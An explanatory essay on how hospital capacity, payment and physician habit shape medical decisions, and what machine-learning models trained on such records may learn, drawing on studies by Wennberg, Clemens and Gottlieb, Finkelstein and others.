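# What AI learns from expert decisions driven by supply rather than need

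## What does it mean for supply rather than need to drive an expert's decision?

Doctors decide who enters hospital, who has an operation and who comes back for another visit, and most of these decisions leave a record. Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on these records to predict or recommend what a doctor would do. The recorded decisions depend on medical judgement, but also on how many beds are free, how the hospital earns its money and what colleagues nearby usually do.

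Two women in their seventies have the same heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. Both have grown more breathless over the past week. The first lives near a hospital with empty beds, and her doctor admits her. The second lives where the wards are full, so her doctor raises the dose of her medicine, sends her home and arranges a check two days later. Neither doctor has broken a rule. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) uses worsening heart failure to explain how the supply of beds affects such decisions. The doctor weighs the physical signs, the medical history, the family at home and the patient's wishes, and even doctors who know the guidelines often disagree about the right choice. Doctors don't knowingly weigh the number of beds in the district, but it still affects how ill a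 patient must seem before they admit her.

Need is the benefit a patient can expect from a service, compared with not receiving it. Supply is whatever shapes the decision from the provider's side: capacity (beds, staff, machines, free appointments), payment and habit. A decision is supply-driven if different capacity, payment or habit would have changed it for the same patient.

By this definition, the decision to admit the first woman and the decision to send the second home are both supply-driven. The term does not imply that a decision was right or wrong. The shortage of beds harmed the second woman if a week in hospital would have saved her life, and the spare bed harmed the first if all she got from her stay was an infection. A single record cannot show whether a decision was supply-driven, because it shows what the doctor did with the beds available, not what the same doctor would have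 done with more. Researchers can look for supply-driven decisions only by comparing places or professionals across many patients. When similar patients receive a service more often in one place than in another, researchers call this practice variation.

### Need, demand and preference

Need differs from demand, which HealthKnowledge's *The uses of epidemiology and other methods in defining health service needs*, a British teaching text on public health, defines as the services that people ask for. The text also distinguishes both from use. Someone with a cold who asks for antibiotics is demanding care they don't need, while someone with dangerously high blood pressure and no symptoms needs care but doesn't ask for it. *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* (Delamater, Messina and colleagues, 2013) points out that patients and professionals also often judge need differently,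 so unmet need and unnecessary care exist side by side. A hospital's records show use, but they don't directly show need or demand.

Demand moves with supply. A patient usually cannot judge whether another scan is worth having and relies on the doctor, who may earn money from the scan. The doctor's advice can then raise demand above what the patient would ask for with the doctor's knowledge, which economists call supplier-induced demand. *Unique patterns of healthcare utilization*, a study of a new hospital in the Israeli city of Ashdod, attributes this problem to the gap in knowledge between doctor and patient. It cites an Australian case in which the opening of an emergency department raised the region's emergency visits by 18% while the population grew by only 3%. We can't tell from the count of visits whether people had been going without care they needed or the new department drew in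 people who could have stayed at home.

Supplier-induced demand is a narrower idea than supply-driven decision-making. A doctor who sends a woman home because no bed is free makes a supply-driven decision without inducing demand. So does a surgeon who, out of a habit picked up in training, operates on a patient who would have agreed to anything.

A patient's need can depend on her preferences, because benefit is not always a single quantity. For early breast cancer, a surgeon can remove the tumour alone (lumpectomy) or the whole breast (mastectomy). Wennberg and Peters (2002), in *Unwarranted Variations in the Quality of Health Care*, report that the two operations had the same effect on survival in trials. After a lumpectomy, however, a woman needs radiation and runs some risk that the cancer returns in the breast, while with a mastectomy she loses the breast. Which operation benefits her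 more depends on how she weighs these outcomes, so a surgeon cannot determine it by measuring the tumour.

### Tonsils, beds and Vermont

Evidence that treatment depends on place dates back to 1938, when the English physician J. Alison Glover published a study of tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils, among schoolchildren. Lecture slides by Goodman (2019) reproduce the figures: 5.7 operations per 100 children in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge. The yearly total for England and Wales rose from 42,004 in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931, then fell by a third over the next three years. The health of children's throats probably did not differ that much between towns or change that fast. Large differences between places have persisted. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* cites a 2015 Australian government report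 in which children's rates varied 6.5-fold between areas.

Around 1960 Milton Roemer, a public health researcher, asked the same question about hospital beds rather than operations. Roemer studied a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but can learn from, in which a single hospital added a large number of beds. The conclusion that hospital beds, once built, get filled became known as Roemer's law. GAO (1991), a review by the US General Accounting Office, the audit office of Congress, explains the mechanism. When beds are scarce, doctors admit only the seriously ill. As beds multiply, they also admit less ill patients whom they would otherwise have treated elsewhere. Roemer assumed that insurance paid the bill, so cost did not deter patients.

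The study that founded the modern field came from Vermont. John Wennberg, a physician trained in epidemiology, ran a federal programme to bring new medical techniques to northern New England, and wanted to know where care was lacking. He and the biostatistician Alan Gittelsohn grouped the state's towns into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents used most, and worked out how much care each population received. They had expected to find widespread underservice, according to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (Bronner and Goodman, 2022). But *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) reported wide differences between neighbouring communities in resources, use of services and spending. Tonsils again provided the most vivid example. In one town, 20% of children had lost theirs before the age of 15, compared with 60% in the next town, according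 to the Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy*.

Vermont was small, rural and homogeneous, so it was hard to explain such gaps by differences among patients. Use of a service rose and fell with the number of local physicians offering it, and areas with more resources and higher spending did not have lower death rates. The 1973 paper concluded that too much care, and the illness that care can cause, was as real a possibility as too little, according to *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*, a guest column in the Kent Stater, a student newspaper. According to Goodman and Goodman, other researchers first ignored these findings, then attacked them, then replicated them.

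### Three classes of care

Wennberg later sorted medical services into three classes, according to what should decide their use and what actually does. *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) calls variation unwarranted when neither illness nor patients' preferences explain it. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* observes that unwarranted variation is therefore whatever is left after accounting for the other causes. It will also include variation due to illness that nobody measured.

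Effective care has strong evidence behind it and involves no trade-off on which sensible patients would disagree, so everyone who needs it should receive it. The standard example is beta blockers, drugs that ease the load on the heart, for people who have had a heart attack. Wennberg and Peters report that the share of ideal candidates who received the drug ranged from 5% to 92% across 306 American hospital regions, and exceeded 80% in only eight. Patients usually miss out on effective care because of disorganisation, such as the lack of any system to remind doctors.

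Preference-sensitive care covers choices such as lumpectomy or mastectomy. The right rate is whatever informed patients would choose, which nobody knows in advance. In practice, the rate tends to depend on local doctors' opinions. Rates of prostate cancer surgery varied about tenfold between regions, with no relation to the number of urologists. In Maine, doctors treating benign enlargement of the prostate disagreed about whether to operate early to prevent later trouble or only to relieve symptoms. Patients mostly followed their urologist's advice. Goodman and Goodman write that better outcome studies later showed much more incontinence and sexual dysfunction after surgery than doctors had recognised, and that the average patient wanted less surgery than urologists were performing.

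Supply-sensitive care mostly concerns how often a patient with a chronic disease sees a specialist, has a test, enters hospital or goes into intensive care. Medical science offers little guidance on this. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Supply-Sensitive Care*, a 2007 briefing from the research programme that Wennberg founded, notes that a leading annual handbook of medical evidence contained no references on when to hospitalise a patient with heart failure. Without such guidance, the frequency of care depends on capacity. Doctors tend to fill their appointment books, so if a region has twice as many cardiologists, each patient returns after roughly half the interval. Wennberg adds that academic physicians find this hard to believe, because they cannot see how the capacity of their own system compares with that of others and think of themselves as following science.

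Wennberg uses "supply-sensitive" to refer to capacity, so the term is narrower than "supply-driven". He classes a prostate operation done because local urologists favour it as preference-sensitive, even though the same man would not have had it if the urologists' habits had been different.

The Dartmouth briefing compares the 306 regions among patients of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Differences in bed supply were associated with 54% of the variation in admissions for conditions that need no surgery, but with only 6% of the variation for hip fractures. Almost everyone who breaks a hip goes to hospital, so doctors have no admission threshold to adjust to the number of beds. Roemer's law would predict this contrast, though we can learn little from hip fractures about how much heart and lung disease a region has.

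GAO reached a more cautious result. It found 29 American studies but could obtain the necessary statistics for only ten. After adjustment for age, sex, disease rates and other factors, the correlation between capacity and the volume of care was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The Dartmouth figure for non-surgical admissions corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Dartmouth's is a raw comparison restricted to the kind of admission where discretion is widest, while GAO pooled different kinds of care and also adjusted for the number of doctors, which is itself part of supply. Even GAO's weak relation implied that one bed fewer per thousand people would have cut admissions by over 4%. Delamater and colleagues later found a positive relation in Michigan, using more than a million admissions from 2010. Capacity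 seems to play some part in who enters hospital, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

### Labels, policies and trials

GAO also described the opposite explanation, the traditional view of health planning, in which providers study how much illness a community has and build what it requires. Districts with more illness would then have more beds and more admissions, even if no doctor ever admitted a patient because a bed was free. Anyone who trains a model on medical records has the same difficulty telling these explanations apart.

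A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs match a set of examples. For the heart failure patients, each example is a row of data such as age, blood pressure, oxygen level and kidney function. The label is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, so it matters whether developers choose a decision (whether the doctor admitted the patient) or an outcome (whether the patient was alive a month later).

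A policy is a rule that gives a decision, or the probability of one, for each kind of patient. "Admit everyone whose oxygen level is below 90%" is a policy. A doctor's ordinary practice also amounts to a policy, even if nobody has written it down. In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce experts' recorded decisions, so that its policy comes as close as possible to theirs.

Judging decisions by their outcomes raises the problem of confounders, which affect both the decision and the outcome and so distort the decision's apparent effect. The confounder is usually severity of illness. In an invented example, 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital, 200 of them severely ill and 800 mildly ill. Admission lowers each patient's risk of dying within a month by a quarter, from 20% to 15% for severe cases and from 2% to 1.5% for mild ones. Doctors admit 180 of the severe cases and 80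 of the mild ones. About 28 of the 260 admitted patients die, or 11%, compared with about 18 of the 740 sent home, or 2.5%. The raw death rate is about four times as high among admitted patients, even though admission lowered the risk for both groups.

A randomised trial removes the distortion by assigning the service at random. If a random half of each group is admitted to hospital, 4.2% of the admitted patients die, compared with 5.6% of the others, which shows the true reduction of a quarter. Such trials are scarce for supply-sensitive care. The Dartmouth briefing says that, apart from a few studies of how to manage chronic disease, nobody had done the research on individual patients that could show how much of this care is enough.

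That leaves the records of ordinary practice, where the two women with heart failure appear as two rows with the same age, the same oxygen level and opposite labels. Unless somebody added a column for it, neither row includes the number of beds free that day. When a model is trained to fit millions of such rows, how much of what it learns reflects the patients' need, and how much reflects the supply around them?

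## How far do capacity, payment and habit change what doctors do?

How much a model can learn about supply from medical records depends first on how strongly supply affects the decisions recorded in them. Researchers can separate the effect of hospital beds from the effect of illness only when the supply of beds changes for reasons other than patients' health.

### Capacity

Such changes happen every day in newborn intensive care. A neonatal intensive care unit has a fixed number of beds, and the number empty on a given day depends largely on which babies happened to arrive in the days before. An economist used this variation to study 3.1 million births in California and nearly 700,000 in New York, mostly during the 1990s. For each baby, he or she counted the empty beds on the day before the birth and checked whether doctors admitted the baby to the unit. The economist compared only babies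 born in the same hospital in the same month, which removes the effects of lasting differences between hospitals and seasonal changes in infant health.

One more empty bed raised a baby's chance of admission to intensive care by 0.16 percentage points in California, where 15.5% of all babies were admitted, and by 0.14 points in New York, where 13.2% were. In both states that is an increase of about 1%. The average baby arrived when about 2.5 beds were free in California and 10 in New York. The economist estimated from this range that between 2.5% and 10% of the babies in intensive care were there because a bed was available, or 1,200 to 4,900 babies a year in California.

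The effect depended on how ill the baby was likely to be. Below a birth weight of 1,500 grams, an extra bed raised admissions by only 0.4% in California and had no detectable effect in New York. Just above 1,500 grams, a weight that doctors use as a rule of thumb, the effect jumped. Relative to the usual admission rate, it was largest among babies just under 2,500 grams, who might or might not need intensive care. These are marginal patients, meaning those whose treatment would change if supply changed slightly.

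Babies born on emptier days were slightly sicker. Adjusting for birth weight cut the California estimate from 0.25 points to 0.16 and halved the one for New York. Further adjustment for twins, birth defects, the mother's age, her insurance and many other factors barely changed either estimate. To explain what remains, any other difference in health would have to be sizeable and unrelated to all of these factors. California's records didn't directly show who entered intensive care, so the economist inferred it from long stays and high charges. New York's records did show it, and the result there was nearly the same. Although nobody assigned the beds at random, the design comes close to an experiment.

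The evidence on heart procedures is weaker. In a percutaneous coronary intervention, a cardiologist opens a narrowed heart artery with a balloon or a stent, a small metal tube. This can save a patient's life during a heart attack. For patients with stable heart disease, trials have found that it prevents no more deaths than medicines alone, and their results conflict on whether it relieves symptoms. In *Supply of interventional cardiologists and the provision of lower-value Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*, Gaffney, Chalmers and colleagues (2026) classed the procedures on stable patients as lower-value and compared 1,580 American hospitals using Medicare records from 2019 to 2021.

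They sorted the hospitals into five groups by the number of physicians per capita in the region who performed the procedure. Lower-value procedures made up 17.3% of the total in the group with the fewest physicians and 22.6% in the group with the most. The rate of lower-value procedures per 1,000 Medicare patients was three times as high in the regions with the most physicians as in those with the fewest (7.9 versus 2.6), while the rate of all other procedures was nearly twice as high (23.4 versus 12.5).

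Gaffney and colleagues also found that each extra physician went with 225 extra procedures, but this figure is weak evidence about cause. They counted as suppliers only physicians who had done at least 11 of these procedures on patients in traditional Medicare in 2020, so a region with many procedures would have many such physicians almost by definition. The lower-value share is a better measure because the definition doesn't force it to rise. The gap in that share between the top and bottom groups barely changed after adjustment for heart disease in the population, age, income and type of hospital, going from 5.83 points to 5.77. Still, billing records don't show how narrow a patient's arteries were or which tests came before the procedure, and cardiologists may settle where they expect many stable patients who want the procedure. Gaffney and colleagues accept that the correlation cannot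 prove causation.

### Payment

Medicare sets a doctor's fee by multiplying three numbers:

fee = conversion factor × relative value units × geographic adjustment

The conversion factor is a national dollar amount, $37.90 in 2005. Relative value units measure the resources a service takes, and the geographic adjustment accounts for local rents, wages and insurance costs. A service worth two units would have earned about $75.80 where the adjustment was 1.00 and $77.30 where it was 1.02.

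In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89, which abruptly changed many doctors' fees. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) uses the merger as a natural experiment, following a 5% sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. Wisconsin, for example, went from eight areas to one, which tended to raise fees in the countryside and lower them in the cities. Neighbouring Minnesota had a single area throughout, so its rural counties give an idea of what would have happened in rural Wisconsin without the change. The average fee increase was 1.8%, and the average decrease was 1.5%.

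A 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care in the long run. For each 1% rise in fees, care increased by 0.8% in the first two years, 2.0% in the next two and 1.5% after that. The long-run estimate of 1.5% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to above 3%. The estimate for the third and fourth years is more precise and clearly positive.

Sicker patients are unlikely to explain the result. Illness would have had to rise just after the merger, in the particular counties whose fees the merger raised. Before 1997, there was no sign that care was growing faster in those counties, and adjusting for patients' chronic illnesses barely changed the result. Clemens and Gottlieb also let rural and urban counties follow separate trends, because fees rose mostly in rural areas.

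Most of the response came from procedures that doctors can choose to do or not, such as cataract surgery, joint replacement and colonoscopy. These made up a third of all care but two-thirds of the increase. Cancer treatment, dialysis and the repair of broken hips, which leave doctors less discretion, responded much less. Doctors moved towards more intensive services, while the number of patients and the number of services per patient hardly changed.

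Payment can also create capacity. A scanner is expensive to buy but costs little to run for one more patient, so a modest rise in fees can lead a practice to buy one, and the practice then has a reason to use it. In Clemens and Gottlieb's data, physicians other than radiologists performed only 13% of MRI scans but accounted for most of the growth in scanning that followed higher fees. The estimates are rough, but they suggest why the response took years and why the number of machines in a region partly reflects what insurers paid some years earlier.

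Clemens and Gottlieb found evidence that Medicare's doctors provided less care when fees fell. Federal budget forecasters had assumed that doctors would provide more, making up 30% to 50% of the money lost in a fee cut. Clemens and Gottlieb had too little data to compare fee cuts and rises separately, or to show what happened to privately insured patients.

### Habit and belief

Doctors' decisions also differ when beds and fees are the same. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) describes research in which a typical doctor wrote two-thirds of their antipsychotic prescriptions for one drug, and different doctors favoured different drugs. Other researchers followed patients whose family doctor had retired or moved away, and found that those who switched to a doctor with a more expensive style began to receive more expensive primary care.

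In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, Molitor (2018) studied cardiologists who moved from one region to another. If a cardiologist moves from a region where doctors perform a procedure on 40% of eligible patients to one where they perform it on 50%, Molitor estimates that the cardiologist's own rate rises by six to eight percentage points within the first year and then stays there. Cardiologists who left the same region for very different ones had practised alike before they moved, so they had evidently not chosen destinations to suit their existing style.

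Molitor concludes that a doctor's surroundings account for 60% to 80% of the regional differences in cardiologists' behaviour, leaving 20% to 40% for what doctors carry with them, such as training and personal conviction. Surroundings include both the hospital's capacity and local habit, meaning the example of colleagues. A doctor who moves also sees different patients. The comparison before the move shows that the doctors were alike, but not that the patients at the two destinations were. Researchers can compare those patients only on the characteristics in the records.

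*Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this problem by asking cardiologists and primary care doctors how they would treat invented patients, described in written cases called vignettes. One was a 75-year-old man with severe heart failure who had symptoms even at rest and was already taking the best available medicines. Guidelines advised against giving such a patient an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm, but 62% of cardiologists would have recommended one always or most of the time. In the second case the patient was 85. The guidelines called for every doctor to raise palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, but only 44% of cardiologists and 47% of primary care doctors would usually have done so.

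Cutler and colleagues labelled doctors "cowboys" if they consistently chose intensive treatment beyond the guidelines and "comforters" if they consistently discussed palliative care. About a quarter were cowboys. In a separate survey of older patients, 73% said they would like a heart test even if their doctor thought it unnecessary. The researchers matched both surveys to Medicare spending in 74 regions on patients in their last two years of life.

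The doctors' answers, together with how often they would ask a patient to return, explained 62% of the variation in spending between regions. The patients' answers alone explained 20%, and adding them to the doctors' raised the total only to 66%. Where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher, spending was about 12% higher. Cutler and colleagues estimate that if no doctors were cowboys, all were comforters, and follow-up visits stayed within the guidelines, spending at the end of life would fall by 35% and total Medicare spending by up to 12%. They call this calculation conjectural.

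Every doctor read the same case, so differences in illness cannot explain why the answers differed. Doctors used to very sick patients might have read more illness into the case, but doctors in the poorest regions, if anything, asked patients back less often. The evidence linking answers to spending is weaker because it is a correlation between regions, with answers from an average of about six cardiologists and eight primary care doctors in each. The patients' survey may also have measured preferences less accurately than the doctors' survey did.

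Payment, type of practice and pressure from colleagues explained at most 16% of the differences between doctors' answers in this study, and Cutler and colleagues attribute most of the rest to what doctors think works. But a doctor who has spent ten years in a hospital with plenty of beds may believe admission works because of that experience. This may be why the study seems to contradict Molitor's, in which doctors' convictions matter less than their surroundings. Cutler and colleagues surveyed doctors who had already had time to absorb local habits, and Molitor's results suggest that many would have answered differently after a move.

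Some unsupported beliefs might simply be gaps in knowledge. Jonathan Vandergrift of the American Board of Internal Medicine and colleagues tested this in a July 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reported by HealthDay (2026). They compared 7,089 general internists' scores on a test of clinical knowledge with the care their 898,365 Medicare patients received. Of the patients whose doctors scored in the lowest quarter, 31.0% received at least one of 25 low-value services in a year, compared with 28.6% of those whose doctors scored in the highest quarter. One of the clearest differences was in prostate cancer screening for men aged 75 and over.

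This is an association, and high scorers may work in different places or see different patients. Even if knowledge caused the whole gap, the gap would be small compared with the rate among the best-informed doctors, more than a quarter of whose patients still received a service of this kind.

### How pay, belief and skill combine

Currie and colleagues bring these influences together in one model. A patient either needs an intensive treatment or is better off without it. The doctor cannot see which, but observes a signal that averages +1 for patients who need the treatment and −1 for those who don't. The signal contains random error, which shrinks as the doctor's diagnostic skill, γ, grows. The doctor treats whenever the signal reaches a threshold τ:

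τ = [ln(Δ_L / Δ_H) + ln(p_L / p_H)] / 2γ²

Here p_H is the share of patients who the doctor believes need the treatment, and p_L is the share who the doctor believes don't. Δ_H is what the doctor gains by treating a patient who needs it, which is the patient's benefit plus the doctor's pay. Δ_L is what the doctor gains by not treating a patient who doesn't need it, which is the harm avoided minus the pay given up.

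In an invented example, the right decision is worth 10 for either kind of patient, the doctor believes that half of patients need treatment, and γ is 1. Without a payment, the threshold is 0, and the doctor treats 84% of the patients who need treatment and 16% of those who don't. Adding a payment worth 2 raises Δ_H to 12 and lowers Δ_L to 8. The threshold drops to about −0.2, and the doctor now treats 89% of the patients who need treatment and 21% of those who don't, so the payment increases both useful and useless care. A doctor who earns nothing extra but believes that 60% of patients need treatment has exactly the same threshold and so treats the same patients.

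Skill reduces the effect of payment on unneeded treatment. If γ is 2 instead of 1, the same payment raises unneeded treatment only from 2.3% to 2.9%, because a doctor who can tell which patients need treatment has fewer doubtful cases where money or conviction could influence the decision.

### When supply is short

In the same model, scarce capacity reduces treatment. If a full ward raises the doctor's effort and delay per admission to 2, the threshold rises to about +0.2. The doctor then treats only 11% of the patients who don't need treatment, but also only 79% of those who do, so some useful care is missing from the records.

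California hospitals admitted more newborns to intensive care when more beds were empty. When the unit was full, they more often sent the smallest babies elsewhere, and these transfers account for about a third of the effect of empty beds on those babies' admissions. Neonatologists said they make room for a very sick newcomer by moving a baby who has been there a long time to an ordinary ward. Shortage doesn't explain all of this, because empty beds raised admissions just as much in hospitals that usually had room to spare. But each extra empty bed lowered mortality by 0.17 percentage points among babies under 1,500 grams, about 24% of whom died within a year, and by 0.04 points among those between 1,500 and 2,500 grams, of whom 1.8% died. Mortality didn't change among heavier babies, who made up most births.

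The extra admissions cannot explain all of this. To do so, each one would have had to cut a very small baby's risk of death by 54 percentage points, which is more than twice the average risk. A likelier reason is that nurses and doctors in a crowded unit have less time for each baby. If so, scarcity can harm patients even when their recorded treatment is the same as on a quiet day.

The evidence for adults is more mixed. In the regions with the fewest cardiologists performing coronary procedures, patients had about half as many of the procedures that Gaffney and colleagues did not class as lower-value. Some of those patients may have missed a procedure they needed, though Gaffney and colleagues think greater need, underuse and overuse most likely all contribute to the difference. Clemens and Gottlieb found that a 1% rise in fees lowered the risk of death within four years by about 0.13 percentage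 points among heart patients aged 65 to 74. They found no similar benefit among older patients and no clear effect for heart patients as a whole. For the younger group, a fee cut could mean losing some beneficial care.

### Local and system-wide influences

Most of these studies rely on local influences, which differ between doctors, hospitals or regions, or from one day to the next. For example, one hospital may have three free beds while another has none, or one cardiologist may treat patients more aggressively than another. Comparisons within a health system cannot detect a system-wide influence, which acts on every doctor in that system at once.

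Comparing births within the same hospital and month can miss gradual changes in admissions. If a hospital had built too many beds and slowly begun to admit healthier babies all year round, admissions would have shifted on both quiet and busy days, and the difference between them might have stayed the same. The number of American newborn intensive care units more than doubled during the 1980s and 1990s, so this gradual change could be larger than the daily effect.

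Payment can strongly affect how much care doctors provide across a health system, even when it explains little of the difference between regions. Cutler and colleagues point out that Medicare's fees differ too little between regions to explain why spending per patient varies almost twofold. If care rises by 1.5% for each 1% rise in fees, fees would have to be almost 60% higher in one region than in another to double the amount of care. Doctors still respond when fees change. A generous national fee for cataract surgery would raise the number of operations everywhere, so comparing regions would not reveal its effect.

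Price can influence doctors across the whole system under one insurer and only locally under another. Private American insurers pay widely differing prices. Currie and colleagues describe a study of privately insured patients whose doctors Cutler and colleagues had surveyed. They report that the doctors' beliefs affected treatment less than they did in Medicare, and that the researchers who ran the study suspect price differences played a larger part.

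Doctors across a whole system can share a belief too. When 62% of cardiologists would usually recommend a device that the guidelines advise against, researchers can at least compare their patients with those of the more cautious minority. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries, for long stretches without any such minority. Currie and colleagues suggest that the few patients who recovered afterwards may have strengthened doctors' faith in it. Where every doctor bled the sick, even a complete record of cases would have included no patients who had gone without bloodletting for comparison.

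## How much of the variation comes from patients, and does the extra care help them?

Beds, fees and doctors' habits affect treatment, but patients also differ from place to place. In 2010 Medicare spent $14,423 on the average patient in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. People in Miami may be sicker or want more care, and the two averages don't show how much of the gap comes from patients and how much from local doctors and hospitals. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, separated the two effects by following older people who moved between regions.

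### Patients who move

If the difference between the two cities came entirely from their doctors and hospitals, someone who moved from Miami to Minneapolis would soon receive about as little care as other patients there. If it came entirely from the patients, they would keep using as much care as people in Miami do. The further movers shift towards the average of their new region, the more the place matters.

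In a hypothetical example, average spending per patient is $8,000 a year in one region and $12,000 in another. A man whose care costs $8,000 in the first region moves to the second, and his spending rises to $10,000. That $2,000 rise is half of the $4,000 gap, so half the gap comes from the place. The other half comes from the patients, because his new neighbours, who still average $2,000 more than he does, are sicker or want more care.

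A single mover is weak evidence, since he might have fallen ill that year. People also tend to use more care around the time of a move, wherever they go. If this adds $300, spending rises by $2,300 for people who move to the expensive region and falls by only $1,700 for people who move the other way. Averaging the sizes of the two changes removes the $300 and gives $2,000 again, so researchers need movers in both directions.

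Finkelstein and colleagues put this into an equation:

y_ijt = α_i + γ_j + τ_t + x_it β + ε_ijt

Here y_ijt is the logarithm of the care that patient i used in year t while living in region j. The patient effect α_i covers everything lasting about the patient, such as chronic illness and attitude to treatment, and it moves with the patient. The place effect γ_j covers everything the patient leaves behind. The term τ_t allows for changes over the years, x_it for the patient's age and the number of years before or after a move, and ε_ijt for chance. The place's share of the gap between regions j and k is the difference in place effects divided by the difference in average use:

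place share = (γ_j − γ_k) / (ȳ_j − ȳ_k)

The rest is the patients' share. Because the equation uses logarithms, it compares proportions rather than dollars. The man in the example, who went from $8,000 to $10,000, would therefore count as having closed 55% of the gap to $12,000.

The data covered 2.5 million Medicare patients between 1998 and 2008, about 500,000 of whom moved once between the 306 American hospital regions. Finkelstein and colleagues adjusted for differences in Medicare's prices to compare amounts of care. Around the time of the move, a patient's use of care shifted by about half the gap between the old region and the new one, then stayed level for up to nine years. In the full model, patients accounted for 47% of the difference between regions above and below the median, with a margin of error from about 41% to 52%, and places accounted for the other 53%. Between Miami and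 Minneapolis, the patients' share was only 30%, though that estimate is based on far fewer people.

The share of the variation that comes from patients also depends on whether care is measured in dollars or in logarithms. In dollars, the differences between regions would shrink by 27% if every region had the same mix of patients, and by 72% if every region had the same place effect. These figures need not add up to 100%, because in dollars the two effects multiply. Patients seem to matter less among the heaviest users of care, who count for more in dollars than in logarithms.

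### What the design assumes

The main risk is that people's health changes when they move, in a way that depends on where they go. If people who suddenly fell ill tended to choose regions that treat patients more intensively, we would wrongly attribute to the region care that their illness required. In a national survey, older movers most often said they wanted to be near their children (31%), and only 13% gave health or health services as the reason. A sudden illness would also usually produce a burst of treatment that faded over the following years, and Finkelstein and colleagues found no such pattern. They did find that use of care rose slightly before moves to high-use regions, but the results held when they looked only at the years just before and after a move.

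A habit acquired in the old region could also be mistaken for the patient's own effect. Someone used to seeing a cardiologist every three months might demand the same schedule anywhere. Such a habit should fade slowly, and people leaving high-use regions should adjust less than people arriving in them. But patients' use of care changed as soon as they moved, by similar amounts in both directions. Everyone in the study was at least 65, so the design can't rule out habits formed over decades. Some of what it attributes to patients could be the lasting effect of earlier supply.

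The patient effect includes preferences as well as health, so it also captures demand for tests that would do the patient no good. The place effect may include a sensible response to illness. A region with many heart patients may build more cardiac units and attract doctors trained to use them. Place effects were higher where patients were sicker, and also where more cardiologists reported a preference for aggressive care.

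The share of regional variation that comes from patients differs greatly between services, so the 47% figure for all care is a poor guide to any one kind of decision. Patients accounted for 71% of the regional difference in whether people visited an emergency department and 61% of the difference in preventive care, but only 14% for imaging and 9% for diagnostic tests. A patient decides whether to go to an emergency department, while a doctor usually decides whether to order a blood test.

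### Separating doctors from their surroundings

The place effect includes a region's doctors, beds and equipment, as well as who owns its hospitals and how they organise care. To separate the doctors' part, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues used Medicare records from 1998 to 2013 to follow both patients and doctors who moved (*Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, 2024). Doctors who moved changed the amount of care they provided per patient by only about 40% of the difference between their old and new regions.

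The remaining 60% is not all due to doctors' influence, because some doctors, wherever they work, attract patients who want or need more care. Badinski and colleagues therefore modelled care in two steps. First, the number of different doctors a patient sees in a year depends on the patient and the surroundings. Second, the amount of care each doctor provides depends on the patient, the doctor and the surroundings. Many patients see several doctors, and many doctors treat patients who used to live in different regions, so the model can estimate separate effects for patients, doctors and surroundings.

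Patients accounted for 46% of the difference between high-use and low-use regions, close to the earlier estimate. Doctors accounted for 35%, the surroundings for 13%, and how patients and doctors found each other for the remaining 6%. Of the doctors' 35 percentage points, 20 came from differences between doctors in the same specialty and 15 from the mix of specialties. A region with more specialists and fewer primary care doctors provides more care even if every doctor practises like others in the same field.

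Almost all of the patients' share came from how many doctors they saw, rather than how much each doctor did for them. But patients don't decide alone how many doctors they see, since one doctor may refer them to another. In the model, a local tendency to refer is part of the surroundings. If doctors were responsible for all of the surroundings' effect on the number of doctors seen, the doctors' share would rise from 35% to 68%. The share left for the other surroundings would then be negative, which is possible because they partly offset the doctors' effect. Where doctors did more per patient, the rest of the local system tended to be associated with less care.

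Badinski and colleagues found that in cardiology alone, doctors explained little of the regional difference and their surroundings explained more. This agrees with Molitor's study of cardiologists who moved. A cardiologist needs a suitably equipped room to open arteries, whereas a family doctor can order blood tests almost anywhere, so the two studies conflict less than the overall figures suggest.

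### The dispute over the Dartmouth findings

Before the studies of moving patients, researchers mostly tried to measure illness directly and see how much variation it left unexplained. The Dartmouth group, which grew out of Wennberg's work in Vermont, concluded that it left most of the variation unexplained. In a survey of 15,000 Medicare patients, adjusting for income, self-reported health, diabetes, blood pressure, weight, smoking and other characteristics removed only about 30% of the gap between the highest-spending and lowest-spending fifths of regions. Skinner and Fisher (2010), in *Reflections on Geographic Variations in U.S. Health Care*, estimated possible savings of 20% to 30% if every region could safely reduce care to the level of low-spending regions with equal quality. Peter Orszag, then the White House budget director, cited 30%, or $700 billion a year, in the debate over American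 health reform.

*Why the Geographic Variation in Health Care Spending Cannot Tell Us Much* (Sheiner, 2014) challenged this conclusion by comparing whole states instead of individual patients. Income and Medicare's local prices explained 22% of the variation in spending on hospitals and doctors. Adding just the share of adults with diabetes raised this to 72%, and adding age, race and the share of people without insurance raised it to 81%. The gap between the highest-spending and lowest-spending fifths fell from $2,431 per patient to $348.

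Sheiner argues that a state's diabetes rate is a better guide to health than a patient's own diagnosis. In a state where diabetes is common, people tend to develop it younger, and they may also smoke more or have been uninsured before Medicare covered them at 65. Two patients with the same diagnosis in different states may therefore not be equally ill. Caroline Hoxby, an economist, found this plausible in the paper's published discussion. She pointed out that a person's income in one year is a poor guide to what they usually earn, and that the typical income in their neighbourhood helps to correct it.

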